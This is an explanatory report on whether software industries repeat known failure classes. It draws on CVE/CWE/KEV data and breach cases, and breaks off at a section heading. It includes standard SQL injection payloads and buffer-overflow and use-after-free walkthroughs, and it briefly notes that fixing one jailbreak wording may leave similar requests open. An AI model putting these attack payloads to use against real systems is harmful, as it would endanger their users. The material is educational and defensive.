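# Do software industries stop repeating the same kinds of failure after disasters?

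## What counts as a repeated failure

A software failure occurs when a program does something its makers and users did not intend and someone is harmed. The harm ranges from an online shop going offline for an hour to a radiotherapy machine giving a patient a fatal overdose. After a serious failure, the organisation responsible usually repairs the fault, often publishes an explanation, and promises that the same thing will not happen again. Engineers, regulators and security researchers disagree about how well the software industry keeps this promise. Some of the disagreement is over evidence, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "the same thing".

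### Instances and classes

If someone forgets an electric kettle that is switched on, the water can boil away and the overheated element can scorch the worktop. That accident would be an *instance*, which means one particular bug, outage or accident. It would belong to the *failure class* of kettles that boil dry. A failure class is a set of failures that share a cause and that the same change could prevent. An owner who buys an identical kettle and tapes a reminder to the wall has made an *instance fix*, a repair that deals with one case and leaves the rest of the class possible. A manufacturer who builds in a cut-out, which breaks the circuit once the element gets too hot, is working towards *class elimination*. This is a change of design (in software, a change of language, interface or architecture) that makes the whole class impossible or, because cut-outs and other safeguards sometimes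 fail, very rare. If a kettle without a cut-out burns a kitchen years after cheap cut-outs came on the market, the fire is a *recurrence*, a new instance that happens when the class is already public knowledge and a remedy is available.

The standard software example is SQL injection. Many programs keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. A program is vulnerable if it builds these commands by pasting in whatever the user typed. *CWE-89*, an entry in a catalogue of programming mistakes kept by the US non-profit MITRE, gives the example of a program that lets users search their own items by name. An attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The first apostrophe ends the text early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Because "a" always equals "a", the program returns everybody's items.

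A programmer can patch that one search box by blocking suspicious characters. This instance fix is weak, because attackers find ways round lists of blocked characters, and blocking apostrophes also rejects names such as O'Reilly. The remedy for the class is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. In 2008, according to MITRE, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with one attack string that worked against many different programs, which shows that the class is more than a label.

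Bob Lord, Jack Cable and Lauren Zabierek wrote *Categorically Unsafe Software* as advisers at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They want developers to ask how to prevent all defects of the same kind instead of how to fix one. Drawing on work at Google, they attribute repeated defects to the tools and practices that a company gives its programmers, and they doubt that more training is the best cure.

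Because this report is about industries, a failure counts as repeated even when a different company makes the mistake. A start-up that ships an SQL injection flaw this year repeats a known failure, even if nobody on its staff has made that mistake before. If a programmer wrote a flaw in 1995, before the remedy was common, and a researcher finds it in 2026, it is strictly a leftover from the earlier period. Still, a company that left the code alone for thirty years had ample time to apply the remedy. Vulnerability records give the date a flaw was disclosed but seldom the date it was written, so leftovers and repeated failures are often hard to tell apart.

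### How wide to draw a class

Depending on how broadly we define a kind of failure, we can show that the software industry always learns or that it never does. Under a very narrow definition, the failure behind Cloudflare's 2019 outage will never repeat, because engineers removed the regular expression (a text-matching pattern) that caused it. But if we count every "software error" as the same kind of failure, it causes another outage every day.

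A usable test for a class of failures is whether one known remedy would have prevented all of them. Very narrow classes, such as the single regular expression, also pass, so the class to use is the widest one that passes. The remedy must also be specific enough for an outsider to check whether a company adopted it. "Write correct code" would prevent every failure, but it is too vague to check.

MITRE's catalogue contains something close to this idea. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* sorts weaknesses into four levels of abstraction, from pillar through class and base to variant. A pillar such as "incorrect calculation" names a mistake without indicating where it occurs or what it affects. A base weakness is abstract as well, but has enough detail for a reader to infer specific methods of detection and prevention. SQL injection is a base weakness. (MITRE's own "class" level is broader than this, so a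 failure class in the present sense usually sits nearer to MITRE's base.) Applied to SQL injection and its neighbours, the test gives these results:

| Proposed class | Would one known remedy have prevented every member? |
|---|---|
| Software error | No |
| Injection of any kind, where a component mistakes outside text for instructions | No: the principle is shared, but each target language needs its own mechanism |
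| SQL injection | Yes, if programmers use parameterised queries throughout |
| SQL injection through Hibernate, a particular database library | Yes, but the same remedy covers a wider group |
| The flaw in one search box | Yes, trivially |

Some failures have more than one cause, so they belong to more than one class under the test. The glossary describes chains, in which one weakness leads to another. For example, a number grows too large for its storage, so the program reserves too little memory and writes data past the end of it. Fixing either weakness would have prevented the accident.

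Timing also matters, because people can neglect a remedy only once it exists. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) allow for new vulnerabilities caused by changes in the world, such as faster computers making an old encryption method breakable. Engineers who chose that method while it was still secure did not repeat an earlier mistake.

The test works less well for large outages, where several things go wrong together and it may be unclear which single change would have been enough to prevent the outage. One candidate is the *staged rollout*, in which engineers release a change to a small part of a system first and widen the release only if nothing breaks. Outages caused by releasing a bad change everywhere at once then form a class that is neither too broad nor too narrow. If no one can name such a remedy, the test doesn't define a class, and calling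 an outage a "repeat" means only that it looks like an earlier one.

### What CVE, CWE and KEV record

Most of the numbers in this field come from three public lists, all with US government backing. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives a public identifier to each disclosed vulnerability, a flaw that somebody could exploit to do damage. MITRE launched it in 1999, and by 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*, more than 460 organisations were authorised to assign identifiers. Many are software suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. The supplier normally decides first whether to number a flaw. If it declines to number one that is already public, or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides.

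The CVE Program's counting rules affect every statistic based on its data. Two flaws should get separate identifiers if developers can fix them independently. A flaw in shared code gets one identifier however many products contain that code, but if ten companies each make the same mistake in their own code, each mistake should get its own. When a repair is incomplete, the programme lets the organisation that assigns identifiers decide whether to issue a new one or keep the old one, so a botched repair may appear in the data as a repeat or not appear at all. CVE covers only security flaws, so it normally doesn't record outages that companies cause themselves or medical devices that miscalculate doses with no attacker involved.

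CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is MITRE's catalogue of the types of mistake behind vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* recounts that researchers sorted more than 1,500 CVE records, each identifying a single vulnerability, into roughly 290 types, and the first public draft of CWE followed in March 2006. Because these types are close to classes of failure, yearly CWE rankings figure heavily in arguments about recurrence. The rankings depend on CVE records being given the right type. The organisation that assigns the CVE identifier can add a CWE type, and analysts at NIST, the US standards institute, add types to records in its National Vulnerability Database. But Lord and colleagues complain that many of the assigning organisations are not diligent about it, and a record with no type, or the wrong one, is left out of the count for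 its class.

KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of active exploitation, and users can take a clear action, such as installing an update. Exploitation includes failed attempts, even an attack on a decoy machine, but excludes scanning and researchers' demonstrations. An entry is therefore good evidence that attackers tried to use the flaw, but it doesn't measure the damage. CISA (2026) requires federal agencies to consider KEV status, along with factors such as how exposed the machine is, when they set patching priorities.

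### Four measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the *raw count* of vulnerabilities, but it depends on how hard people look as well as how much there is to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, by one tally, the number of CVEs published this year passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker stood at 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Code is unlikely to have become twice as bad in a year. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

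Counts of exploited flaws have grown more slowly than counts of disclosed ones. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, while Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities over those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck puts the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited at a steady 1.4% or so. At that rate, 100,000 CVEs would include about 1,400 exploited ones, ten times Google's figure, so the two evidently count exploitation by different rules.

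A class's *share of all vulnerabilities* corrects for extra searching if people search equally hard for every class. That condition now looks doubtful, since Google's researchers found that AI is changing which types of flaw people discover, as well as how quickly they discover them. A class's share can also fall just because another class has grown.

*Vulnerability density*, the number of vulnerabilities found per million lines of code, corrects for the size of the software. It is the best of these measures for judging whether programmers make a mistake less often, though it too depends on what people find. The public has most reason to care about *harm per unit of use*, such as deaths per million treatments or minutes offline per customer per year. Calculating it requires figures for both damage and use, and software companies seldom publish both.

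An invented payroll company shows how far the measures can part.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2 million | 6 million |
| SQL injection flaws found | 40 | 60 |
| All vulnerabilities found | 100 | 120 |
| SQL injection's share | 40% | 50% |
| SQL injection flaws per million lines | 20 | 10 |
| Payslips issued | 10 million | 50 million |
| Payslips stolen through these flaws | 1,000 | 10,000 |
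| Stolen per million issued | 100 | 200 |

The number of SQL injection flaws found has risen by half, but the number per line of code has halved. If the searching was equally thorough in both years, the company's programmers now leave the mistake in their code less often. SQL injection still makes up a larger share of all flaws, because the density of other flaws fell faster, from 30 per million lines to 10. Customers are also twice as likely to lose a payslip, perhaps because each remaining flaw now exposes more data. The head of engineering can truthfully report progress, though a customer could reasonably disagree because of the higher risk, and the company has not eliminated SQL injection by any of these measures.

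### What a post-mortem contains

Outages and accidents have no equivalent of the CVE number, and much of the evidence about them comes from *post-mortems*, which are written accounts of an incident, its causes and the changes meant to prevent another. A full post-mortem gives a timeline, the effect on users, and how staff noticed the problem and restored service. It then separates the trigger, such as a faulty configuration file, from the conditions that let it do so much damage, and ends with a list of actions, ideally each with a named owner and a deadline.

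Readers can usually tell an instance fix from an attempt at class elimination by the post-mortem's list of actions. "Correct the file" is an instance fix, while "make the system reject any file of this form" is closer to class elimination. Software engineers took much of the practice of writing post-mortems from older industries. Lord and colleagues describe how aviation experts look past the proximate cause to the contributing factors, and recommend changes to training, maintenance and cockpit design. In software, the company that failed usually writes the post-mortem and decides whether to publish it, so the public collection is neither complete nor impartial. The published actions are also things the company intends to do, and readers rarely learn how many it carried out.

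### Three views, and the bearing on AI

On one view, the software industry has long known what causes its most common mistakes and how to prevent them, but keeps making them because vendors benefit from selling first and patching later.

On a second view, care, training and testing may make a class of failure less frequent, but it ends only when a new language, interface or architecture makes the underlying mistake impossible.

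The third view is that complex systems repeat old patterns of failure in new forms. Their failures come from parts interacting in ways nobody foresaw, so engineers can fix the cause of each outage and still have a similar one later.

These views matter beyond conventional software because some AI developers rely on *iterative deployment*, in which they release AI systems step by step and use the failures they see to make later systems safer. Part of the argument for this approach is that laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything millions of users will do. But it works only if repairing one failure also prevents similar ones. A developer who sees a model give dangerous instructions in response to a cleverly worded request can train it to refuse that request, but may not know whether the training covers only that wording or all requests of the same kind. Conventional software offers decades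 of evidence on how often repairs prevent similar failures, though its developers had the advantage of being able to read their own code.

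## Injection flaws and the view that known failures keep coming back

The pessimistic view is strongest for injection flaws, because programmers have known the cause for more than twenty-five years and the remedy takes almost no new code. In September 2026, MITRE marked the twentieth anniversary of its catalogue by writing that "recurring weaknesses remain" and still add to the spread of vulnerabilities. A month earlier, CISA had released a review of two years of attacks. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, the agency attributes the survival of such flaws to the culture of software companies, since the technical problem has a known solution.

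### How SQL injection works and what stops it

Take a website with a login form. The program receives a name and a password, and looks for a matching row in its table of users. A careless programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

If Alice types her name and the password "tulip", the database receives a sensible command:

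```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'tulip'
```

An attacker who doesn't know the password types `alice' --` as the name and any word as the password. The database now receives this:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = 'anything'
```

The apostrophe after "alice" closes the name. Two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. It returns Alice's number, and the site logs the attacker in as Alice. Attackers can also append a second query that reads other tables, and on some databases they can add a separate command that deletes records or runs a program on the server.

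The weakness lies in sending one string of characters with no mark to separate what the programmer wrote from what the visitor typed. A parameterised query restores the separation:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program sends this template first. The database parses it to work out the command's structure, which is one table and two comparisons. The program then supplies the two values, which replace the question marks. Parsing is already over, so `alice' --` cannot close the name or start a comment. The database looks for a user whose name is exactly those nine characters, finds none, and the login fails.

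The main advantage of a parameterised query over a filter that blocks suspicious characters is that the programmer doesn't have to foresee any particular attack. But the question mark used as a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column. A programmer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by still has to put text into the command, and should check that text against a fixed list. Parameterising also protects only the query it is used in, and no mainstream programming language forces programmers to use it for the next one instead of joining strings.

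Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the same confusion in a web browser. A visitor posts a comment that contains a short program between script tags. The site copies the comment into its page, and every later reader's browser runs the program as though the site's owner had written it. The program can act as that reader, for example by changing an email address or ordering a payment. Sites can prevent this by encoding the text so that the browser displays the script instead of running it. Encoding is more complicated than parameterising a query because a web page mixes several languages, and text that is harmless in a paragraph can be dangerous inside a link or a script.

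### Heartland, TalkTalk and MOVEit

Security researchers usually cite a December 1998 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* as the earliest public description of SQL injection. Jeff Forristal, writing as "rain.forest.puppy", showed that visitors to some websites could add their own commands to those the site sent to Microsoft's database server. He wrote that Microsoft did not consider this a problem. Java already offered parameterised queries, which prevent such attacks, by 1997. PHP, which many early websites used, had no built-in support for them with the popular MySQL database until 2004. That delay partly excuses PHP programmers who made the mistake in 2000, but those still making it in 2010 had no excuse.

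In December 2007 attackers used SQL injection in a web form to enter the corporate network of Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. Heartland said the code behind the form was eight years old. The attackers spent months getting to the payment systems, where they recorded card numbers in transit. US prosecutors later charged Albert Gonzalez and two others with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and four other companies, the great majority from Heartland. The breach cost Heartland about $140 million.

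In October 2015, attackers stole the personal details of 156,959 customers of TalkTalk, a British telephone and broadband company, including the bank details of 15,656. They got in through old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired with Tiscali's UK business in 2009 and had lost track of. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, fined TalkTalk £400,000. It found that attackers had used SQL injection against the pages twice in the three months before the breach, without TalkTalk fixing the flaw. TalkTalk put its total cost at about £60 million and lost about 100,000 customers.

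The third case had a much wider effect because thousands of organisations had bought the flawed product. It was MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software program for exchanging large or sensitive files. In late May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in it to copy files from customers' servers, then demanded money to keep them private. The security company Emsisoft, working from public disclosures, counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million people. Progress released a patch within days. Over the next six weeks it disclosed several more SQL injection flaws in the product, after its staff and outside researchers had reviewed the code.

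These cases are good evidence that companies leave old mistakes in place, but weaker evidence that programmers keep making new ones. Heartland's form dated from around 2000, only about a year after the *Phrack* article. TalkTalk had owned its vulnerable pages for six years when it was attacked. Investigators at the consultancy Kroll found signs that Cl0p had been testing the MOVEit flaw in 2021, two years before the attack. Customers whose bank details are stolen are harmed either way, but the distinction matters for judging whether programmers have learned.

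### The stubborn weaknesses and CISA's review

For evidence about the whole industry, the pessimists rely mostly on MITRE's Top 25, an annual ranking of software weakness types. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) identifies 15 types that appeared in every list from 2019 to 2023 and sorts them into three loose groups.

| MITRE's grouping | Types in every list from 2019 to 2023 (rank in 2023) |
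|---|---|
| Mishandling of data from untrusted sources | Cross-site scripting (2), SQL injection (3), operating-system command injection (5), improper input validation (6), out-of-bounds read (7), path traversal (8), deserialisation of untrusted data (15) |
| Languages with weak support for memory management or type checks | Out-of-bounds write (1), use after free (4), null pointer dereference (12), integer overflow (14), operations outside a memory buffer (17) |
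| Poor security design | Cross-site request forgery (9), improper authentication (13), hard-coded credentials (18) |

Path traversal means tricking a program into opening files outside the folder it is supposed to use. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile site makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank. MITRE concluded that these 15 types are the hardest to get rid of and called for more focused developer training. Lord and colleagues doubt that such training will work.

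MITRE's latest ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses, published in December 2025, changed little at the top. Cross-site scripting came first again, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that SQL injection moved up one place to second. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) had announced no successor by late November 2026.

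*Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) reports on CISA's review of hostile activity in the US government's fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The review attributes most of this activity to opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed flaws in insecure software, and less to organised groups using previously unknown flaws. In its own announcement, which NASCUS, an association of credit-union regulators, reprints in *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA is slightly more cautious and says that "many" attackers prefer simple, known vulnerabilities.

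According to *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026), a security vendor's blog post, CISA's review lists six weaknesses as the core drivers of real attacks: SQL injection, command injection, code injection, path traversal, improper input validation and missing authentication for a critical function. In four of the six, counting path traversal, a program gives outside text more power than its author intended.

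The most widely reported statistic from the review is 41.5%, the proportion of entries in the KEV catalogue that fall under certain old types of weakness. Journalists disagree about which types. Zorz and Gale both write that the figure refers to MITRE's stubborn weaknesses. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, applies it to weaknesses that MITRE's researchers considered "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago. The first reading is very probably right. Zorz and Gale separately report that three of today's ten most common types would have qualified as unforgivable, and Lagonsin seems to have confused the two findings. He also writes that additions to KEV in 2025 were about 20% above the earlier trend. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the whole catalogue grew by 20%, with 187 additions in 2023 and 185 in 2024. Gale counts 245 for 2025, about a third more than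 in either of those years.

Even when read correctly, the 41.5% figure is less striking than it seems, because MITRE chose the stubborn types for being common, and common types would make up a large part of almost any collection of vulnerabilities. The 25 types in the 2025 ranking account for 28,336 labels on 39,080 records. The stubborn types may therefore be no more frequent among exploited flaws than among flaws in general. The figure supports a narrower claim, that a defence against about 15 well-understood types would stop attackers from using roughly two-fifths of the flaws on CISA's list.

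### The test for an unforgivable vulnerability

The word "unforgivable" comes from a short paper by a MITRE researcher, Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, who proposed five criteria:

- *Precedence*: many other developers, including well-known companies, have already made the mistake.
- *Documentation*: books, articles and other material explain it.
- *Obviousness*: anyone who thinks about possible attacks will see it at once.
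- *Attack simplicity*: the standard attack for that type of flaw works.
- *Found in five*: a tester could find it within five minutes.

A vulnerability is unforgivable if it meets the first two criteria and at least two of the other three. Meeting the first two suggests the developer knew little about security, and meeting the rest suggests nobody tested for it. The login form above meets all five, and Christey's own examples include SQL injection using an apostrophe in a username or password field.

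The standard for what is forgivable changes over time. Christey notes that format string vulnerabilities, another old type of flaw, were rare in 2001. They would have been forgivable then even if a tester could find one in five minutes, but by 2007 they were no longer forgivable. This standard resembles the rule that a failure is a recurrence only once the class is public knowledge and a remedy exists, but it is stricter because it also depends on how easily the developer could have caught the flaw.

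The MOVEit flaw, one of the most damaging SQL injection flaws on record, was certainly a recurrence, but by Christey's test it was probably forgivable. Researchers who reconstructed the attack found that it needed several chained steps before the injected text reached the database. The flaw therefore probably fails on attack simplicity and on the five-minute limit, though it easily meets the first two criteria.

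This also makes CISA's statement about three of the ten most common types hard to interpret. Christey's criteria apply to individual vulnerabilities. An attacker may exploit one cross-site scripting flaw with a plain script tag but need to disguise the script elaborately to exploit another, and Christey says the second flaw is more forgivable even though the type is well known. CISA can fairly say that three types are old, well known and often easy to exploit, but CWE labels don't record how hard each attack was, so nobody can tell from them how many of today's flaws a five-minute test would have caught.

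Christey's paper also makes a more hopeful observation, which pessimists seldom mention. After working on more than 25,000 vulnerabilities, he and his colleagues had seen products pass through regular phases. Obvious flaws come first, then rushed and incomplete fixes, then variants that get around simple protections. Later, developers check or restructure the code systematically, and the most common types of flaw disappear, leaving rare and difficult ones. In 2007 the best-known web servers had already reached the late phases, while internet telephony was at the beginning. If this pattern holds generally, a type of flaw can stay at the top of the rankings for decades even as most products improve, because new products keep starting at the first phase.

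### Rankings, labels and counts

A ranking always has a first place, so the position of cross-site scripting cannot tell us whether programmers produce more or less of it. The formula behind the Top 25 makes this unusually clear. MITRE multiplies a frequency score by a severity score:

score = F × S × 100, where F = (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

Here *n* is the number of CVE records for the type, and n_min and n_max are the numbers for the rarest and most common types. S is calculated the same way from average severity. Suppose the most common type has 5,000 records, the rarest has none and SQL injection has 2,000. SQL injection's F is then 0.4. If programmers become more careful and every count falls by 90%, SQL injection has 200 records and the most common type has 500. F is still 0.4, and the published list looks the same. Fifteen types could therefore stay in the Top 25 for five years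 whether software had generally become much better or much worse.

MITRE reports that records of cross-site scripting rose by over 3,000 between the 2024 and 2025 datasets, and those of SQL injection by almost 1,000. But labelling improved over the same period. The organisations that assign CVE numbers supplied a weakness type for 67% of records, up from 53%. The total number of records grew by about 23%, from 31,770, while labels for Top 25 types grew by 43%, from 19,796 to 28,336. Some of the extra injection flaws would therefore have gone unlabelled a year earlier. MITRE names the less complete labelling in 2024 as one cause of the increase.

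The rules for counting labels also changed. Until 2024 MITRE converted every label to one of 130 simplified types, so a precise label counted towards a broader parent. For 2025 it used the labels without converting them, which sharply reduced the counts for some types. MITRE gives the example of CWE-269, improper privilege management, which fell off the Top 25 with 219 records. It would have had 633, probably enough to stay on the list, if the narrower types beneath it had still counted towards it.

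The same change may partly explain SQL injection's rise to second place. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that SQL injection overtook out-of-bounds write, a memory error that fell from second to fifth. The new entries in 2025 included specific types of buffer overflow, some of which would previously have counted as out-of-bounds writes, so SQL injection could have moved ahead even if programmers' behavior had not changed.

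The best-known sign of progress in these rankings has the same problem. CWE-119, the broad type for operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, fell from first place in 2019 to seventeenth in 2023. MITRE called this small but encouraging, and suggested that growing attention to memory safety might explain it. But out-of-bounds write ranked first in the 2023 list and out-of-bounds read seventh, and both are narrower names for mistakes that CWE-119 covers. Analysts had evidently moved from the general label to the specific ones. CWE-119 left the list altogether in 2025, which MITRE attributed mainly to the new counting rule and to its own advice against using such an abstract label. Relabelling therefore explains almost all of the fall. MITRE's second example, integer overflow, is no stronger, because MITRE describes a fall from fifth to seventh place but ranks the type fourteenth in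 its own table. Better evidence of progress on memory errors comes from counts within particular products.

CISA and MITRE disagree on which type of flaw is the most common. Gale reports that improper input validation was the most common in the records CISA analysed, while MITRE puts cross-site scripting first. Improper input validation is too broad to pass the test of a single known remedy, since "check your inputs" is hardly more specific than "write correct code". A hurried analyst can file many flaws under it, including some that belong under SQL injection.

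Labelling may now get worse. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, NIST has concentrated its analysis since 15 April 2026 on exploited vulnerabilities and on software that matters to the federal government. Labels for other vulnerabilities will depend on what the assigning organisation provides. CISA has published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data, but outside experts told Starks (2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*) that the plan leaves out software identifiers and that CISA has not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement.

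### Who finds the flaws, and where

The number of published CVEs was rising steeply before AI contributed much. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* reports that submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were about a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. AI tools then added to the increase. *Signs That AI-Assisted Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping Disclosure Volumes* reports that published vulnerabilities rose 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 157% for Mozilla and 476% for GitHub, which handles reports for many open-source projects.

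Many of these newly discovered flaws may be years old. Finding them is mostly good because developers can now remove them, although attackers read the same disclosures. VulnCheck gives the example of a flaw in ActiveMQ, a messaging program from the Apache Software Foundation. A researcher found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and attackers have since exploited it. Participants at a forum in July stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk (CVE Program, 2026).

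Small web plugins account for a large share of reported vulnerabilities. WordPress, which runs more than 40% of websites, lets owners add features through tens of thousands of plugins, many of which have one or two developers. Patchstack, a company that tracks their security, recorded 7,966 new vulnerabilities in the WordPress ecosystem in 2024. About 96% were in plugins, only seven were in WordPress itself, and roughly half were cross-site scripting. All software together had about 40,000 CVEs that year. A flaw in a plugin that runs on fifty sites gets one identifier, the same as a flaw in Windows. MITRE suspects that organisations that assign many identifiers may label flaws differently from other organisations, but it has not analysed them one by one.

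The plugin flaws still count as recurrences, because WordPress gives plugin authors a function for parameterised queries and others for encoding text, and instructs them in its documentation to use both. But the core had seven flaws and the plugins had thousands. This suggests that an experienced team with good habits can almost stop making this mistake, while a large and constantly changing population of small developers repeats it because newcomers keep having to learn how to avoid it.

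Ranking flaws by how often attackers exploit them gives yet another order. Sachin Kode, a security executive quoted by Lagonsin, points out that cross-site scripting is very common in disclosures but near the bottom among the flaws that attackers use. Attackers prefer memory errors and command injection, which can give them control of a whole machine. For this reason, MITRE now publishes a separate ranking of exploited weaknesses, and the latest edition is based on 182 CVE records. Cross-site scripting's first place in the main list is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does.

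KEV has its own drawback as evidence about repeated mistakes, because a new entry can describe a very old flaw. SecurityWeek reports that 94 of the flaws added in 2025 had been public since 2024 or earlier, the oldest of them a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007. An attack through a flaw that old shows that a customer failed to update, not that a programmer repeated a mistake. KEV is also far from complete. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245, according to Gale.

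### What newer frameworks have changed

The fairest test of whether programmers have learned would be the share of applications with an injection flaw, split by the tools used to build them, but few such figures are public. OWASP, a non-profit that studies web security, collects results from companies that test applications. In the data for its 2021 report, each type of injection flaw appeared in about 3% of tested applications on average, and the most common type appeared in 19%. OWASP ranked injection first in its 2017 list, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Like MITRE's rankings, these are relative, and the tested applications belong to companies that care enough to pay for testing.

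Injection flaws have probably become less common in applications built with modern frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for websites. Django, a popular framework for the Python language, turns a request such as "find the user called Alice" into a parameterised query, so the programmer may never write any SQL. React, which many developers use to build web pages, encodes text by default. To create the flaw, a programmer has to bypass these defaults, for instance by using a React feature whose name begins with "dangerously".

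Google has taken this furthest. Its engineers built frameworks in which the compiler or the browser rejects text that has not gone through an approved encoding step. They report that hundreds of complex applications built on these frameworks together average less than one cross-site scripting report a year. Google is describing its own products, and few companies have its resources, but differences in counting could hardly explain such a low number. Ordinary frameworks offer weaker protection. Most let programmers write raw SQL for unusual queries, and Django's developers have patched SQL injection flaws in Django itself.

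Cross-site scripting therefore has a very different history in Google's frameworks than in WordPress plugins, although programmers in both places could read the same books. This counts against the more sweeping pessimistic view that the industry as a whole cannot learn. It fits better with the idea that a workplace's tools and habits determine whether a known mistake recurs.

### Recurrence in established products

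Given these objections, the rankings show little about trends. MITRE's and CISA's data don't show whether the rate of injection flaws per line of new code has risen or fallen since 2019, and the evidence from frameworks suggests that it has fallen in many settings. Although better labeling may increase the number of recorded cases, the objections don't undermine the simpler claim that companies still sell products with SQL injection flaws, that attackers still find these flaws, and that the results can be severe.

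Small developers are not solely to blame. In July 2025, CISA added an SQL injection flaw in FortiWeb, a web application firewall made by the large security company Fortinet, to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. Customers put FortiWeb in front of their websites to block attacks, including SQL injection. Researchers who analyzed the product found that it copied text from a visitor's request directly into a database command before the visitor had logged in. Fortinet sold SQL injection detection, so its programmers must have had access to people who understood the problem.

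These records don't show whether pessimists are right that such cases happen because vendors gain by selling first and patching later. A CVE entry doesn't record whether a manager cut short a review or a programmer was tired. In Fortinet's case, ignorance is an unlikely cause, because the company's fix used a parameterised query. More publicity about SQL injection therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the flaw.

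## Memory safety and the view that a class ends when design rules it out

If programmers who know about a mistake still make it, a company can try to make the mistake impossible. Conditional optimists think a class of failure ends only this way. Their main evidence comes from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. This class is far wider than SQL injection, but it still has a single known remedy, a memory-safe programming language, which prevents nearly all such errors.

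### Buffer overflows and use after free

Most operating systems and browsers consist largely of C and C++, two languages that let a program work directly with memory addresses. This fragment of C contains a *buffer overflow*:

```
char name[8];
int is_admin = 0;
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves eight bytes for a name, and the second stores a number recording whether the visitor is an administrator. Suppose the compiler places the number directly after the name. The third line copies the visitor's input into `name`, byte by byte, until it reaches the zero byte that ends a piece of text in C. It never checks whether the input fits. If a visitor sends twelve characters, eight fill `name` and the other four overwrite `is_admin`. The number is no longer zero, so the program treats the visitor as an administrator.

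An input too long for its buffer can overwrite the address of the instruction the program will run next, and an attacker who chooses the new address can take over the program. Reading past the end of a buffer is dangerous too, as in Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys on web servers.

Memory-safe languages store each array together with its length. If a Rust or Java program tries to read the ninth element of an eight-element array, it compares the element's position with the array's length and stops with an error before accessing the memory.

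In a *use after free*, the program uses memory that it has already given back:

1. Alice logs in. The program obtains a block of memory for her session, which includes the address of the routine that delivers her messages.
2. Alice logs out and the program frees the block, but another part of the program still has the block's address.
3. An attacker sends some data of the same size, and the program stores it in the newly free block.
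4. The other part of the program looks in the block for the address of the delivery routine, finds bytes that the attacker chose, and jumps to wherever they point.

Java prevents this with a garbage collector, which reclaims a block only when no part of the program can reach it. Step 2 therefore cannot happen while another part still has the address. But the collector uses extra memory and processor time, which is one reason programmers of kernels, firmware and browsers stayed with C and C++.

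Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, gives the same protection without a collector. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but the compiler checks that no loan outlasts it. It rejects this code:

```
let r;
{
    let session = String::from("alice");
    r = &session;
}
println!("{}", r);
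```

`session` goes out of scope at the closing brace, but the last line still uses the borrowed reference `r` to print it. Equivalent C code would compile and might seem to work for years.

Some jobs, such as controlling hardware or calling C code, need operations that Rust's compiler cannot check. Programmers may use these only inside blocks labelled `unsafe`, where they must avoid memory errors themselves. Rust also does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, stresses this limit in Campos Ortiz (2026), *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust*. For example, a Rust program that builds an SQL command by joining strings is as open to injection as a PHP program that does the same.

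### Fifty years of warnings

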